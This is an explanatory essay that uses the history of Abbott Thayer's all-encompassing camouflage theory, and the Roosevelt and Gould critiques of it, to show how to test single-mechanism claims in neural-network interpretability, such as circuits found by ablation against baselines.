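# Testing how far a single explanation reaches: Thayer's theory of animal camouflage and one-mechanism accounts of AI behaviour

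## Animal colour, neural networks and what it means to explain them

A single-mechanism explanation accounts for all, or nearly all, of a range of cases with one mechanism or principle. A well-documented example from the history of biology is Abbott Thayer's theory of animal camouflage. Thayer, an American painter, worked out in 1896 why so many animals are dark above and pale below, and by 1909 he had stretched his theory to cover nearly all animal colour. Theodore Roosevelt, the former US president and an experienced field naturalist, published a long attack on the theory in 1911. In 1940 the British zoologist Hugh Cott set out a classification of animal colour that included Thayer's principle as one of several.

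Researchers now make similar claims about artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. They may trace a behaviour to one small group of components, or a chatbot's whole manner to a character it has learned to play. No published work appears to compare these claims with the camouflage debate, so the analogy here is new and has to be judged on its merits. It is more about the researchers than about flamingos or chatbots. In both fields, researchers start with a real finding and have to decide how much it explains.

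### What animals use colour for

Individuals of a species differ, their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Variants that help animals survive and breed therefore become more common over the generations without anyone choosing them, a process called natural selection. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin gave the red grouse as an example. Its plumage matches the heather it lives in, and hawks hunt by sight, so a grouse that stands out is more likely to die before it breeds. When biologists call a colour an adaptation "for" concealment, they mean that selection kept it because it conceals the animal. Concealment is then the colour's *function*. Some colours have no function, such as the red of blood, which comes from the pigment that carries oxygen. The olm, a cave-dwelling amphibian, looks pinkish only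 because its blood shows through pale skin.

The most familiar function of animal colour is concealment, as when a mottled moth is hard to see on bark. Bright colours are harder to explain. *Macroevolution of protective coloration across caterpillars reflects relationships with host plants* recounts that conspicuous caterpillars baffled Darwin, because caterpillars have no mates to attract and their colours ought to draw predators. Alfred Russel Wallace suggested that the bright ones were probably toxic and that predators should eat only the dull ones. Later work has supported his suggestion in many species, and biologists now call such colours warning coloration.

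Once predators avoid a warning pattern, a harmless species can benefit by copying it, which is called mimicry. Several harmless American snakes have bands like those of venomous coral snakes. If they are mimics, their bands should have appeared only after coral snakes did. *The biology of color* (Cuthill, Allen and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, reports that a dated family tree of the snakes showed this order. The tree also showed that snakes had gained and lost the mimicry many times, although biologists had tended to think of it as a stable end-point.

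Other colours have nothing to do with predators. The peacock's train attracts peahens. Dark pigment in human skin blocks ultraviolet light. *Benefits of insect colours* explains that, in insects, darker outer shells are generally thicker and keep out parasites and microbes. The thickness provides part of that protection and the darkness may be partly a by-product, but the pigment also contributes to the insects' immune response.

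A single pattern can also serve several functions. Cuthill and colleagues observe that researchers usually look for one key function, although a colour pattern may be under several selection pressures that often pull in opposite directions. They give the example of human skin, whose colour varies between populations as a compromise between protection against strong sunlight, which dark skin provides, and the need to let in enough ultraviolet to make vitamin D where sunlight is weak, which paler skin does better. Some high-contrast patterns blur into the background from afar and become conspicuous close up, so the same pattern can hide an animal from a distant predator and warn off a nearby one.

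### How a trait works and what it is for

Flamingos get their pink colour from carotenoids, pigments they cannot make and take from their food, largely shrimps that got them from algae. This is a good explanation of how flamingos become pink, but it leaves open what the colour is for. It is compatible with Thayer's answer, that the pink hides the bird against a pink sky at dawn or dusk.

In a 1963 paper, Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch researcher of animal behaviour, divided questions of this kind into four types, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges in a two-by-two table. Two of them, mechanism and development, concern how an individual comes to have a trait, and the other two, evolutionary history and function, concern how the species came to have it. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied the scheme to machines in 2019, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural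 Networks* (2024) restates it for research on the internal workings of AI systems.

| Question | Asked about a flamingo's colour | Asked about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which pigments make the feathers pink? | What inside the system causes the behaviour? |
| Development | How does a grey chick turn pink? | Which data, design and training methods gave the system the behaviour? |
| Evolutionary history | How did the bird's ancestors come to put such pigments in feathers? | Which incentives shaped the kinds of system now in use? |
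| Function | What does being pink do that explains why selection kept it? | What purpose does the system serve, or what consequences does it have? |

A trait's evolutionary history can differ greatly from its present use. Cuthill and colleagues describe an enzyme that first altered carotenoids in the retinas of birds and only later made red bills and plumage possible. The machine column is looser than the animal one because chatbots do not come from a breeding population. *Concept 1*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's outline of "machine behaviour", acknowledges the fundamental differences but keeps a limited role for selection, in that a machine's effects make machines of its kind more or less common.

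Tinbergen did not regard his four questions as fully separate. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, quotes his description of the scheme as "pragmatic rather than logical" and points out that the questions overlap, since survival value is one of the things that drive evolution and explaining development requires describing causes. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a recent paper on human evolution, calls the questions logically distinct, which is more than Tinbergen claimed. Its practical advice is still sound, because many disputes are resolved once the parties see that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

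The dispute over Thayer's flamingo cannot be settled that way, because he and his critics were answering the same question, what the colour is for, and could not all be right. Tinbergen insisted that such questions are open to experiment, and Taborsky quotes him as saying that "the ultimate test of survival value is survival itself".

Here, *mechanism* means the parts and steps that produce an effect, in an animal's appearance or in a network's output. In camouflage, this includes the pattern's effect on a viewer's eye as well as the pigment. For example, a deer's dark back and pale belly offset the shading that light from above would give a solid body, so the deer looks flatter. This mechanism is called countershading, and its function is concealment. Thayer made claims about both mechanism and function, whereas claims about neural networks are mostly about mechanism. This difference limits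 how far the comparison can go.

### Why a visible network still needs explaining

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Numbers representing the input pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, for every fragment of a word). To write a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

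Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They begin with random values, so at first the model is no more likely to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" than with "spoon". They run it on an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities with the word that follows. Then they calculate which way to move each weight to make that word more likely, and move every weight slightly. After a very large number of these corrections, the model continues most text fluently. Further training makes it a usable assistant. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes this stage as using either examples of a behaviour or rewards, which score the model's own outputs and make higher-scoring ones more likely.

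Developers thus design the training, not the particular behaviours it produces. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the result "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anyone who has the weights can read each one and recompute any output exactly. But they can't tell from a list of several billion multiplications which ones mattered for a given answer, or what the model would do with a slightly different question. Single neurons often have no clear function either, because they respond to unrelated inputs.

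Watching the outputs is not enough either, because different procedures can give the same outputs. In many programming languages, quoted text can open with a single or a double quotation mark but must close with the same one. A code-writing model that always gets this right might carry the type of the opening mark forward to the end, or it might use whichever mark is more common in the file. Both procedures give the same output in a file with only one kind of mark, but a file that mixes the two kinds distinguishes them.

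Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say that researchers in this field seek mechanistic explanations, which describe the parts and activities whose organisation produces a behaviour. Such an explanation is useful because people can learn from it what to change in order to change the result. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which of these is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports prediction and control.

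If they are right, anyone who attributes a behaviour to "one mechanism" also has to name the level of description. A single part at a coarse level may be forty parts at a finer one, so a researcher cannot determine the number of mechanisms from the network alone. Some divisions are still better than others, because they predict the effects of an intervention.

### Circuit, ablation and baseline

A *circuit* is a set of components inside a neural network said to carry out a particular task. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give an unusually clear example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to few others, and then looked for the parts that close a quotation. The circuit they found has two neurons in an early layer, five of the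 channels that carry information between layers, and one attention link, which brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. The circuit encodes single and double marks separately near its start, and the attention link carries the type of the opening mark to the place where the quotation must close, so the first of the two procedures is the right explanation for this model.

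Gao and colleagues report that making the weights sparser makes the model somewhat less capable, and that they have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their attempts to explain ordinary, densely connected models in the same way are preliminary. The example shows what a circuit is, but it is poor evidence that a commercial chatbot contains circuits as neat as this one.

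*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* compares interfering with a network's internals to making an experimental lesion in an animal. Suppose a researcher disables the attention link in the quotation circuit. If the model then picks the wrong closing mark about half the time but otherwise writes code as before, the link was necessary for that task and for little else. In the reverse test, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

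Researchers can neutralise a component in more than one way. Gao and colleagues replaced the activity of each discarded component with its average. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that setting the activity to zero usually gave much smaller circuits for the same level of error. The reported size of a circuit therefore depends on the researcher's method as well as on the network.

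A *baseline* is the result a method gives when the claimed mechanism is known to be absent. A researcher could run the search for a quotation circuit on an untrained copy of the model, whose weights are still random and which cannot close quotations. If the search returns an equally neat diagram there, the neatness of the original diagram is not evidence that the trained model has a quotation circuit. Camouflage experiments also need baselines, because a count of the countershaded baits that survive a day among birds means little without a count for plain baits put out in the same wood.

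### The steps in order

Five steps follow from the camouflage debate, and they apply to a claim about a neural network in the same order.

1. State the claim exactly, with its *scope*, the range of cases for which its author puts it forward. "Countershading hides many animals" and "all animal colour conceals" differ enormously in scope, and evidence for the former does little for the latter.
2. Check that some possible observation would count against the claim, and that its author did not pick the examples because they fitted.
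3. List the *rival explanations*: other accounts of the same observation that predict something different in at least one test.
4. Run those tests. An observation that every rival predicts equally well cannot decide between them, however striking it is.
5. Measure *coverage*, the share of the cases, or of the measured effect, that the explanation accounts for, and set it against a baseline.

The order matters. If a claim has no fixed scope, its defenders can narrow it to avoid any counterexample, so nobody can test it against a rival. Coverage comes last because covering ninety per cent of cases doesn't favour an explanation over a rival that covers the same cases.

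## State the claim exactly: how Thayer's theory grew from 1896 to 1909

A claim is hard to judge if its wording changes while people argue over it. Thayer's claim changed over thirteen years, and he published often enough that a reader can follow the changes almost sentence by sentence. He started from a discovery that has held up.

### How countershading works

Thayer announced his discovery in April 1896 in *The Law Which Underlies Protective Coloration*, a six-page article in *The Auk*, an American journal of ornithology. Outdoors, most light comes from above, so the top of a solid object looks brighter than its underside, and this difference helps viewers see that it is solid. Painters add the same shading to make an apple look round on a flat canvas. Thayer noticed that many animals are darkest where the sky lights them most and palest where the shadow falls, so their colouring and the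 shading cancel out.

A worked example shows how exact the match has to be. Suppose an evenly overcast sky sends 1.0 unit of light to every level surface, and the ground reflects 0.2 of it. An animal's back faces only sky, so it gets 1.0 unit. Its belly faces only ground and gets 0.2. Its side faces half sky and half ground, so it gets half of each, or 0.6. The brightness of each part is the light it gets times its reflectance, the fraction of that light it sends back.

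| Part of the body | Light received | Brightness if every part reflects 0.10 | Reflectance needed to look as bright as the back | Resulting brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Side | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Belly | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The plain animal looks five times as bright on top as underneath, while the countershaded one looks equally bright all over because its reflectance rises in the same proportion as the light falls. Over snow that reflects 80% of the light, the belly would need to be only a quarter more reflective than the back.

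An animal can look flat and still be easy to see. The ground in the example has a brightness of 0.20, so the countershaded animal would stand out against it as a flat patch half as bright. To disappear, it also needs background matching. Its back has to reflect 0.20, like the ground, which requires 0.33 on the sides and 1.00, a perfect white, on the belly. On paler or darker ground the back changes, but the belly must still be white. In *Concealing-Coloration in the Animal Kingdom*, Gerald and Abbott Thayer (1909) reported something close to this in desert animals, which shade from sand-colour to white, and in the sandpipers of muddy banks, which shade from very dark to white. The book is the fullest statement of the theory. Gerald, Abbott's son, wrote the main text, and Abbott wrote the introduction.

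The example ignores the shadow the animal casts on the ground beneath it and assumes a cloudy day. Gerald Thayer admitted that direct sun interferes with the effect, but he thought this a minor matter because he wrongly believed that the whole sky gives more light than the sun. With the sun high in a clear sky, direct sunlight brings several times as much light to level ground as the blue sky does. Any one coat can therefore be right for only some kinds of light. If an overhead sun added four units, the back in the example would receive 5.0 units and the side only about 1.0, so a coat shaded for cloudy weather would leave the side looking a third as bright as the back.

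Edward Poulton, an Oxford zoologist, saw the principle before Thayer did. In 1888 he described the pupa of the purple emperor butterfly, which is 8.5 millimetres thick but looks as flat as a leaf because it is whiter where its roundness would otherwise show as shadow. He had also found pale outgrowths on a caterpillar that hide the dark groove between its body and the twig, and he believed that they were common in one group of moths. Thayer agreed with Poulton about how the mechanism works but proposed it for most of the animal kingdom.

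### The painted grouse and the wooden eggs

Naturalists in 1896 already thought that a grouse on the forest floor was hard to see because it was brown like its surroundings. Thayer tested this explanation against his own with a dead ruffed grouse. He tinted its pale underparts brown to match the untouched back, in effect ablating the countershading, and set the bird up again in a lifelike position. If brownness hid the grouse, more brown should have hidden it at least as well. Instead the bird became conspicuous, as did a woodcock he treated the same way.

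Six months later he reported a better demonstration in *Further Remarks on the Law Which Underlies Protective Coloration*. He made wooden eggs about the size of a woodcock's body and stood them on wire legs, six inches above the bare ground of a city lot. He painted two of them earth-colour all over and the rest in a gradation from earth-colour on top to pure white underneath. He asked a naturalist to look for them from forty or fifty yards away. The naturalist saw the two plain eggs at once but could not find any of the others until he was within six or seven yards, even though Thayer told him exactly where to look. One graded egg had bright blue and red spots on its back, each as big as a silver quarter. The naturalist noticed the spots as he came near, but took them for details of the ground beyond.

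The plain eggs served as a baseline and differed from the graded ones only in their paint, so the result is hard to explain by anything else. It is still one trial with one human viewer. Thayer also advised artists to paint each egg after placing it, which fits the shading to that exact spot and light, whereas a grouse keeps the same coloring as it moves around. The eggs show that countershading can hide a solid body from a person. Later experiments would have to test whether it hides birds from hawks, and more trials with wooden eggs could not show how many animals depend on it.

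### From "most" to "all"

In 1896 Thayer said his law was responsible for "most of the phenomena of protective coloration except those properly called mimicry". By mimicry he meant an animal's looking like something else, as when a startled screech owl stretches itself to resemble a dead stub. He listed other exceptions: some birds and flying insects whose bold patterns break up the body's surface (an idea he credited to the naturalist Henry Walter Bates), the males of many pheasants, and skunks and bears, which he thought did not need shading because they are nocturnal. He also left room for sexual selection. He never counted the animals behind that "most", but a reader could tell many of the cases he claimed from those he did not.

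The first extension concerned "banner marks", bright patches such as a deer's white rump, which other naturalists thought helped animals recognise each other. Thayer (1900), in *Arguments Against the Banner Mark Theory*, argued that they serve concealment. Some of his evidence was good. He pointed out that closely related woodland hawks have nearly identical bars under their wings, which makes the bars a poor way to tell species apart, and that the three least barred American birds of prey spend most of their time in open country, away from twigs and trunks. That comparison could have gone against him. His new claim ranked concealment first among several functions. He called it "of paramount importance" but did not deny that markings also help recognition, and he warned that anyone who assigns a marking to a single purpose "speaks inaccurately", because every feature owes its existence to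 the sum of its uses.

Thayer (1903), in *Protective Coloration in its relation to Mimicry, Common Warning Colours*, applied the ranking to butterflies, which supplied many of the best-known cases of mimicry and warning colour. He accepted that both exist, but he thought most butterfly wings were pictures of flowers and the shadows between them. He also argued that a bold pattern hides its wearer because part of it merges with whatever lies behind. His example was a skunk, an animal that had been an exception to the rule in 1896. He once saw one crossing a snowfield. Its white back vanished against the snow, and the remaining black made a grotesque shape that nobody would have recognised as a skunk.

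Thayer allowed that bright wings might warn predators when they failed as camouflage, but added, "My main point is that they first of all conceal." He called only one kind of colouring intrinsically revealing: "unshiny, bright monochrome", meaning a single bright, matt colour. This narrow exemption did not cover a peacock, for instance, because he argued in the same paper that a shifting sheen makes a surface harder to see.

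By 1907 Thayer had dropped the exemption. In *Protective Coloration*, a letter to *The Auk*, he wrote that "all patterns and colors, upon all animals whatsoever" are perfect pictures of the background against which an enemy or victim sees the animal at the critical moment. He made two exceptions, for animals that live in the dark and for those that neither hunt nor have hunters. He explained that he had presented this result to the American Ornithologists' Union in 1904, but the reporters had missed it. By his own account, he first made the universal claim about a year after a paper that still allowed for warning colours.

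Thayer was able to extend his theory because he redefined matching. Other writers had asked whether an animal resembles its surroundings in general, but he asked whether it resembles the background directly behind it, as a particular predator or prey animal sees it. A frog looking up at a white heron sees it against the sky, and the heron looking down at a brown frog sees it against mud, so both match. Thayer was right that viewpoint matters, but his definition also means that an animal can count as concealed even if every naturalist who has met it found it conspicuous.

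Thayer made another change in the letter. He wrote that in his forthcoming book he would claim only that patterns always conceal animals, not that they exist to do so. An optical demonstration can support a claim about this effect, but a claim about function needs evidence that selection kept the pattern because of the effect.

In *Concealing-Coloration in the Animal Kingdom* the Thayers made both claims. Gerald promised in the preface to show the concealing power of animals' colours, whatever had produced them. Abbott argued in the introduction that concealment is so valuable that devices which achieve it "demand no further reason for being". He granted that markings serve other purposes in a minor way, much as a hunter's rifle can serve as a club. He also doubted that there was any warning colour, mimicry mark or sexually selected colour that was not also the best conceivable camouflage.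 Gerald stated as an axiom that "all markings and patterns whatsoever" make their wearer less conspicuous in ordinary outdoor conditions. The Thayers now held that flamingos matched the sky at dawn and dusk, and that the white on a skunk was also a picture of the sky.

The book kept mimicry as a second principle but defined it differently. Gerald Thayer used the word for any resemblance to a definite object, including a twig or a leaf, and gave it "a very insignificant part" among the higher animals. His father's introduction went further and treated the idea that one species imitates another as a mistake about what the markings do. A critic and a defender could both have quoted the book accurately while discussing different claims.

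Abbott Thayer offered a demonstration of his wider theory much like the one with the wooden eggs. A naturalist had told him that the coral snake, with its red, black and gold rings, was "the most conspicuous object in Nature". Thayer laid five imitation snakes on bare ground. Four were each a single colour (black, scarlet, gold or earth-colour), and the fifth had a coral snake's rings. From about twelve yards the naturalist saw all of them except the ringed one. The result is striking, but Thayer mentions countershading only on the ringed snake, so the test does not separate the effect of the rings from the effect of the shading. It also does not rule out warning coloration, because rings that blend in at twelve yards may still stand out close up, where a predator would need the warning.

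### Why patterns stretched further than shading

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1986), in *Ailes roses dans le couchant*, the French translation of an essay from the year before, went through Thayer's writings in chronological order to find out how a good naturalist came to claim that flamingos are coloured to match the sunset. In Gould's reconstruction, Thayer used concealment to explain more and more of the colours attributed to display or mimicry, article by article, until only animals of a single bright colour were left. Flamingos were the last obstacle to a complete theory, so the claim about them, though wrong, was not a random folly.

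Gould considers disruptive coloration, which he dates to 1903, the decisive step. He argues that countershading is hard to confuse with anything else, so it offers little to extrapolate from. Disruptive coloration, however, uses stripes, spots and coloured patches, which animals also commonly use to threaten and court, and an enthusiast could reinterpret all of these markings as camouflage.

Disruptive patterns already appear in the 1896 article, where Thayer credited the idea to Bates. In *Concealing-Coloration*, Thayer (1911) claimed the idea as his own and said he had credited Bates because he was misinformed. His own word for such patterns, "ruptive", appears in the 1909 book but not in the 1903 paper. He therefore had the idea from the start but changed how he used it. In 1896 he treated bold patterns as cases where another principle applied instead of his law. By 1903 he was using them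 to extend concealment to animals that his law did not fit.

Gould's explanation of why this worked still holds after the correction, and the arithmetic above supports it. Countershading requires the back to be darker than the belly, by a specific amount for a given kind of light. Under a cloudy sky, over ground that reflects 20% of the light, the belly has to reflect five times as much as the back. Measuring a skin can show that it doesn't meet this requirement, and a skunk visibly doesn't, because it is white on top and black below.

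Disruption, as the Thayers used it, set no such requirement. In their account, a patch concealed the animal by matching the background or, if it did not match, by cutting up the animal's shape. Gerald Thayer wrote that a pale stripe on the wings of many birds usually represents a grass stem with its shadow, but that it divides the bird in two "picture or no picture". Every patterned animal has patches that do one or the other. Disruptive coloration is a real form of camouflage, but the Thayers worded the idea too loosely. A stricter version that said where the patches must lie, for instance at the edge of the body, would exclude some patterns.

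### A record of the claim

Four entries are enough to keep track of a claim like Thayer's.

- **Date.** Give the year when the author first made the claim as well as the year of publication, if they differ.
- **Claim.** Keep close to the author's wording, and note whether it concerns how something works, what effect it has or what it is for.
- **Scope.** Record which cases the claim covers and also under what circumstances. Thayer's two kinds of scope moved in opposite directions. His range of animals grew from most to all, while the circumstances shrank from ordinary daylight to the moments when concealment matters most.
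- **Exceptions.** Use the author's own list. When an exception disappears from it, look for the evidence that removed it. The skunk changed sides in 1903, and the evidence Thayer gave was one animal on a snowfield.

Filled in for Thayer, the record looks like this.

| Date | Claim | Scope | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Animals are darkest where most light falls on them, which makes them look flat and hard to see | Most protective coloration, chiefly in animals that stand or crouch still in daylight | Mimicry; some boldly patterned birds and flying insects; many male pheasants; skunks and bears |
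| 1900 | Supposed recognition marks serve mainly to conceal | "Banner marks" on birds and mammals, at rest or in flight from a pursuer | Recognition as a lesser use; the tail of the American sparrow hawk |
| 1903 | Patterns conceal first, and may warn when concealment fails | Butterflies in detail, and most other patterned animals, in the places they are adapted to | Some true warning colours and mimicry; a single bright, matt colour |
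| 1907 (presented in 1904) | All colours and patterns are pictures of the background and always conceal | All animals, as an enemy or victim sees them at the critical moment | Animals that live in the dark; animals that neither hunt nor have hunters |
| 1909 | Colours, patterns and appendages are the best possible camouflage and need no other main explanation | Practically all animals, in the circumstances where concealment would help them most | Resemblance to definite objects, mainly in lower animals; other functions, but only as minor ones |

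## Check that the claim could fail and that the examples were not picked to fit

By 1909 Thayer's claim covered practically all animals, but only in the circumstances where concealment would help them most. When a naturalist reported a conspicuous animal, Thayer could reply that the naturalist had seen it at the wrong moment, which protected the theory from contrary evidence. His way of finding supporting examples would also have worked almost as well if the theory had been false, so the examples were very weak evidence for it.

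### The critical moment

Thayer stated the excuse openly in the introduction to the 1909 book, where he wrote that an animal that looks conspicuous is merely outside "the circumstances for which his concealing-colors are effective". He went further in *The Auk* in October 1911. A feeding hummingbird is one of the most conspicuous birds because it never stops moving, but he had found that a still one among the same flowers was as well hidden as a moth on bark. He concluded that even "almost constant conspicuousness" is no evidence against concealing coloration. In *Concealing Coloration, an Answer to Theodore Roosevelt*, published in August 1912, he wrote that conspicuousness from every viewpoint except the dangerous one "has nothing whatsoever to do with the question".

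This argument is partly sound. If hawks kill most birds of some species on the nest, a colour that hides a sitting bird can spread even though the bird stands out for the rest of the day. But the argument needs independent evidence of when the animals are in danger. If the only sign that a moment is critical is that the animal is hard to see then, the claim is circular and no observation could count against it.

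Gould considers the difficulty of refuting Thayer's claim the central weakness of his science. To refute Thayer, a naturalist would have had to spend years establishing that an animal never enters the spot where it would vanish, and Thayer could still have replied that a real emergency had not yet come. Gould connects this appeal to rare emergencies with Thayer's view of natural selection. Thayer thought selection was strong enough to build an elaborate pattern for an advantage that an animal might need once or twice in its life. Roosevelt, like most biologists then and since, did not think selection was that strong.

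Thayer did sometimes name the moment, and for the zebra it was when a stalking lion is close enough to spring. He told doubters to check the lion's view by planting a staff a little over four feet high, the height of a zebra's shoulder, in twenty places and looking at it from ten or fifteen feet away with their eyes no more than three feet up. He predicted that the top would nearly always stand against the sky. This prediction is definite but safe, because on level ground anything taller than the viewer's eye level rises above the horizon. The test also doesn't show whether stripes against the sky confuse a lion. Thayer thought they would do so best at a reedy drinking place, but Gould objects that zebras seldom go among reeds.

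Thayer gave no such moment for other African animals. He acknowledged that hartebeests and gnus were neither countershaded nor white on top, but felt confident that he could soon discover the reason by studying their habits in Africa.

### The flamingo at sunset

Thayer went to the West Indies to look at flamingos and, as Gould tells it, lay in the mud to see them from the height of an alligator or anaconda. From there the birds seemed to merge into a pink sky. The 1909 book has a plate of pink flamingos blending into the clouds at dawn or dusk.

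The zoologists Barbour and Phillips answered him in *Concealing Coloration Again* in April 1911. They pointed out that the Bahamas had no alligators or anacondas, and that flamingos ate small molluscs, which are not shy, so a bird of any colour can pick them up. The supposed protection would in any case be "of value but a few minutes each day". Gould adds that flamingos feed all day.

Barbour and Phillips also objected that a bird between a viewer and the setting sun looks dark whatever its colour, because its unlit side faces the viewer. Thayer was indignant, since he had already said so seven times in his book. He had, but the admission changes the claim considerably. A flamingo's lit side does resemble a sunset, but anyone who can see that side has the sunset behind them and sees the bird against the opposite part of the sky. To that viewer, Barbour and Phillips wrote, the bird would be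 "the only pink thing in the sky". The Thayers had anticipated this in the book, where they wrote that the pink very often spreads to both sides of the sky.

A flamingo vanishes only when the sun is near the horizon and the colour has reached the opposite side of the sky. The predator must also be on the sunward side of the bird, and low enough to see it against the sky instead of the water. Each of these conditions began as a difficulty for the theory, and the Thayers used each to define the critical moment more narrowly. They needed evidence that predators attack flamingos more at such moments than at others. Without it, the bird's match with the sky has no known connection with its survival.

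### An hour spent finding a background

Thayer wrote frankly in the 1911 article that he would take a bird and "spend an hour in finding" vegetation, a position and a viewpoint that made it indistinguishable. He knew that critics credited the result to his ingenuity, but he thought he was finding out which background the bird matched, so that he could ask whether its enemies or prey would commonly see it against that background. He pointed out that no costume could match more than one type of background.

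The second step could have produced evidence against Thayer's theory if he had decided which backgrounds were common before he began to look. But he wrote that the procedure "invariably" established concealing coloration, and he did not explain how he judged which backgrounds were typical. J. A. Allen (1911), in *Roosevelt's 'Revealing and Concealing Coloration in Birds and Mammals'*, recalled that very few people who watched Thayer's later demonstrations considered how much depended on artificial or specially chosen backgrounds. Roosevelt made the same objection in a letter to Thayer of March 1912, which Gould prints. He argued that one could stand a blue-rumped African baboon on its head by the Mediterranean and show that its rump matched the water, but that this would reveal nothing about the baboon's life.

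A match between a bird and a background is weak evidence for Thayer's theory if someone found it by trying many backgrounds. Suppose that the theory is false and that the bird matches a randomly chosen background 5% of the time. The chance that sixty tries all fail is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one match is about 95%. Suppose also that a match would be certain if the theory were true. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two chances of finding a match, 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

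| Backgrounds tried | Chance of a match if the theory is false | How strongly a match favours the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1, named beforehand | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |

A reader who gives the theory a 20% chance should raise that to 83% if the bird matches a background named beforehand, but only to 21% if someone found the matching background after searching for an hour. The bird, the background and the photograph may be the same in both cases.

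Thayer's answer in 1912 was that "the number and the perfection of the cases are the evidence". The number of cases can be evidence if the searches were limited. If he had matched a hundred birds, never trying more than sixty backgrounds for any of them, the hundred successes would favour the theory by about 110 to 1, because under a false theory about five of the searches should have failed. If he had allowed himself 120 tries per bird, the same successes would favour it by only 1.2 to 1, and if he had always continued until he succeeded, they would not be evidence for it at all. An exact match is better evidence because it is less likely to happen by luck. If only one background in a thousand could produce it, a single success within sixty tries would favour the theory by 17 to 1. However, Thayer judged the exactness himself, and he thought that only people trained in colour could appreciate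 it.

### One sky for the peacock and another for the pronghorn

The frontispiece of the 1909 book shows a peacock disappearing into a forest. Each part of the bird matches a different background. The blue neck matches the sky through gaps in the leaves, the back matches sunlit foliage, and the wings match bark and rock. A white patch on the cheek looks like a gap with light coming through. The neck also has a second background, because it looks green from above in deep shade and matches the leaves.

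Roosevelt (1911), in *Revealing and concealing coloration in birds and mammals*, objected that the Thayers had used a blue sky to hide the peacock and a white one to hide the pronghorn's rump. He thought an engineer who wrote a report that way would lose his job. Thayer's reason for the difference was that he believed the rump camouflaged the pronghorn at night, and animals that face danger at different hours may need to match different skies. The objection holds if the Thayers chose each sky to fit the colour they had to explain, and they seem to have done so for the peacock. Gould points out that peacocks live mostly in open places, and he asks how the blue neck would hide them in bad weather or from enemies looking from several directions. Roosevelt noted that the peahen would be conspicuous in the very spot that hid her mate. If both birds have the best possible camouflage, they must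 face danger in different places, and that would need separate evidence.

Thayer came close to a fair test in 1911. He challenged doubters to colour a peacock-sized artificial bird so that, in sunlit trees, it showed less than a stuffed peacock "in the first twenty different situations" they tried. Because the first twenty had to count, neither side could discard an awkward result, and a doubter might have won by painting the bird green. But by setting the test in sunlit trees, Thayer assumed the habitat that his critics disputed.

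### Roosevelt and the animals nobody sees

Roosevelt accepted countershading as a real discovery but thought it did little for birds and mammals, which he believed stay hidden mainly through cover and habit. Like most hunters, he had long believed that the cougar's plain, dull coat made it hard to see. Then he realised that cougars are just as hard to find in winter, when snow covers much of their range. He concluded that the coat hardly mattered compared with the animal's caution, stealth and ability to lie still. This argument is better than most in the dispute because it compares the same animal against two different backgrounds. It shows that a cougar can hide without matching the ground, though the coat might still help in summer.

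Roosevelt also found an inconsistency in Thayer's reasoning. Thayer had argued that the scarlet tanager's red and black could not be meant to make it conspicuous, because a conspicuous bird would be a single colour. Roosevelt replied that the cardinal and the summer tanager are a single colour, so by the same argument they must be conspicuous.

The ornithologist Francis Allen (1912), in *Remarks on the Case of Roosevelt vs. Thayer*, then found more than fifty misquotations, misrepresentations and errors of reasoning in Roosevelt's article. Roosevelt ridiculed Thayer for saying that a crouching hare was conspicuous to any "quadruped pursuer" looking up at its tail, when Thayer had written that it was conspicuous to a mouse or a cricket. Roosevelt also attacked countershading with examples such as brown rabbits on green lawns, although Thayer claimed that countershading hid an animal only against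 a background of similar colour and pattern.

Some of Roosevelt's evidence was as selective as Thayer's. He cited photographs of wild birds to show how conspicuous they were. Francis Allen pointed out that photographers choose birds they can see clearly and move the camera until the bird stands out, so their pictures cannot show how a species usually looks. Fieldwork has a similar bias. Thayer wrote that often seeing woodchucks sitting in the clover does not prove that they never go into burrows. A naturalist's memory likewise leaves out the animals he never saw, including those whose colours hid them best.

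This criticism weakens Roosevelt's case without strengthening Thayer's, because nobody knows how many animals went unseen or why. Roosevelt could say that the unseen animals were behind a bush, and J. A. Allen argued that an animal of any colour is apt to escape notice if it keeps still. Thayer mentioned a way to count the animals that observers miss on a mudflat, which is to look for wading birds, then fire a gun and see how many fly up. Several such counts, for birds that matched the mud in colour and birds that did not, would have been better evidence than either man's experience. Francis Allen proposed a similar experiment with bird skins in treetops.

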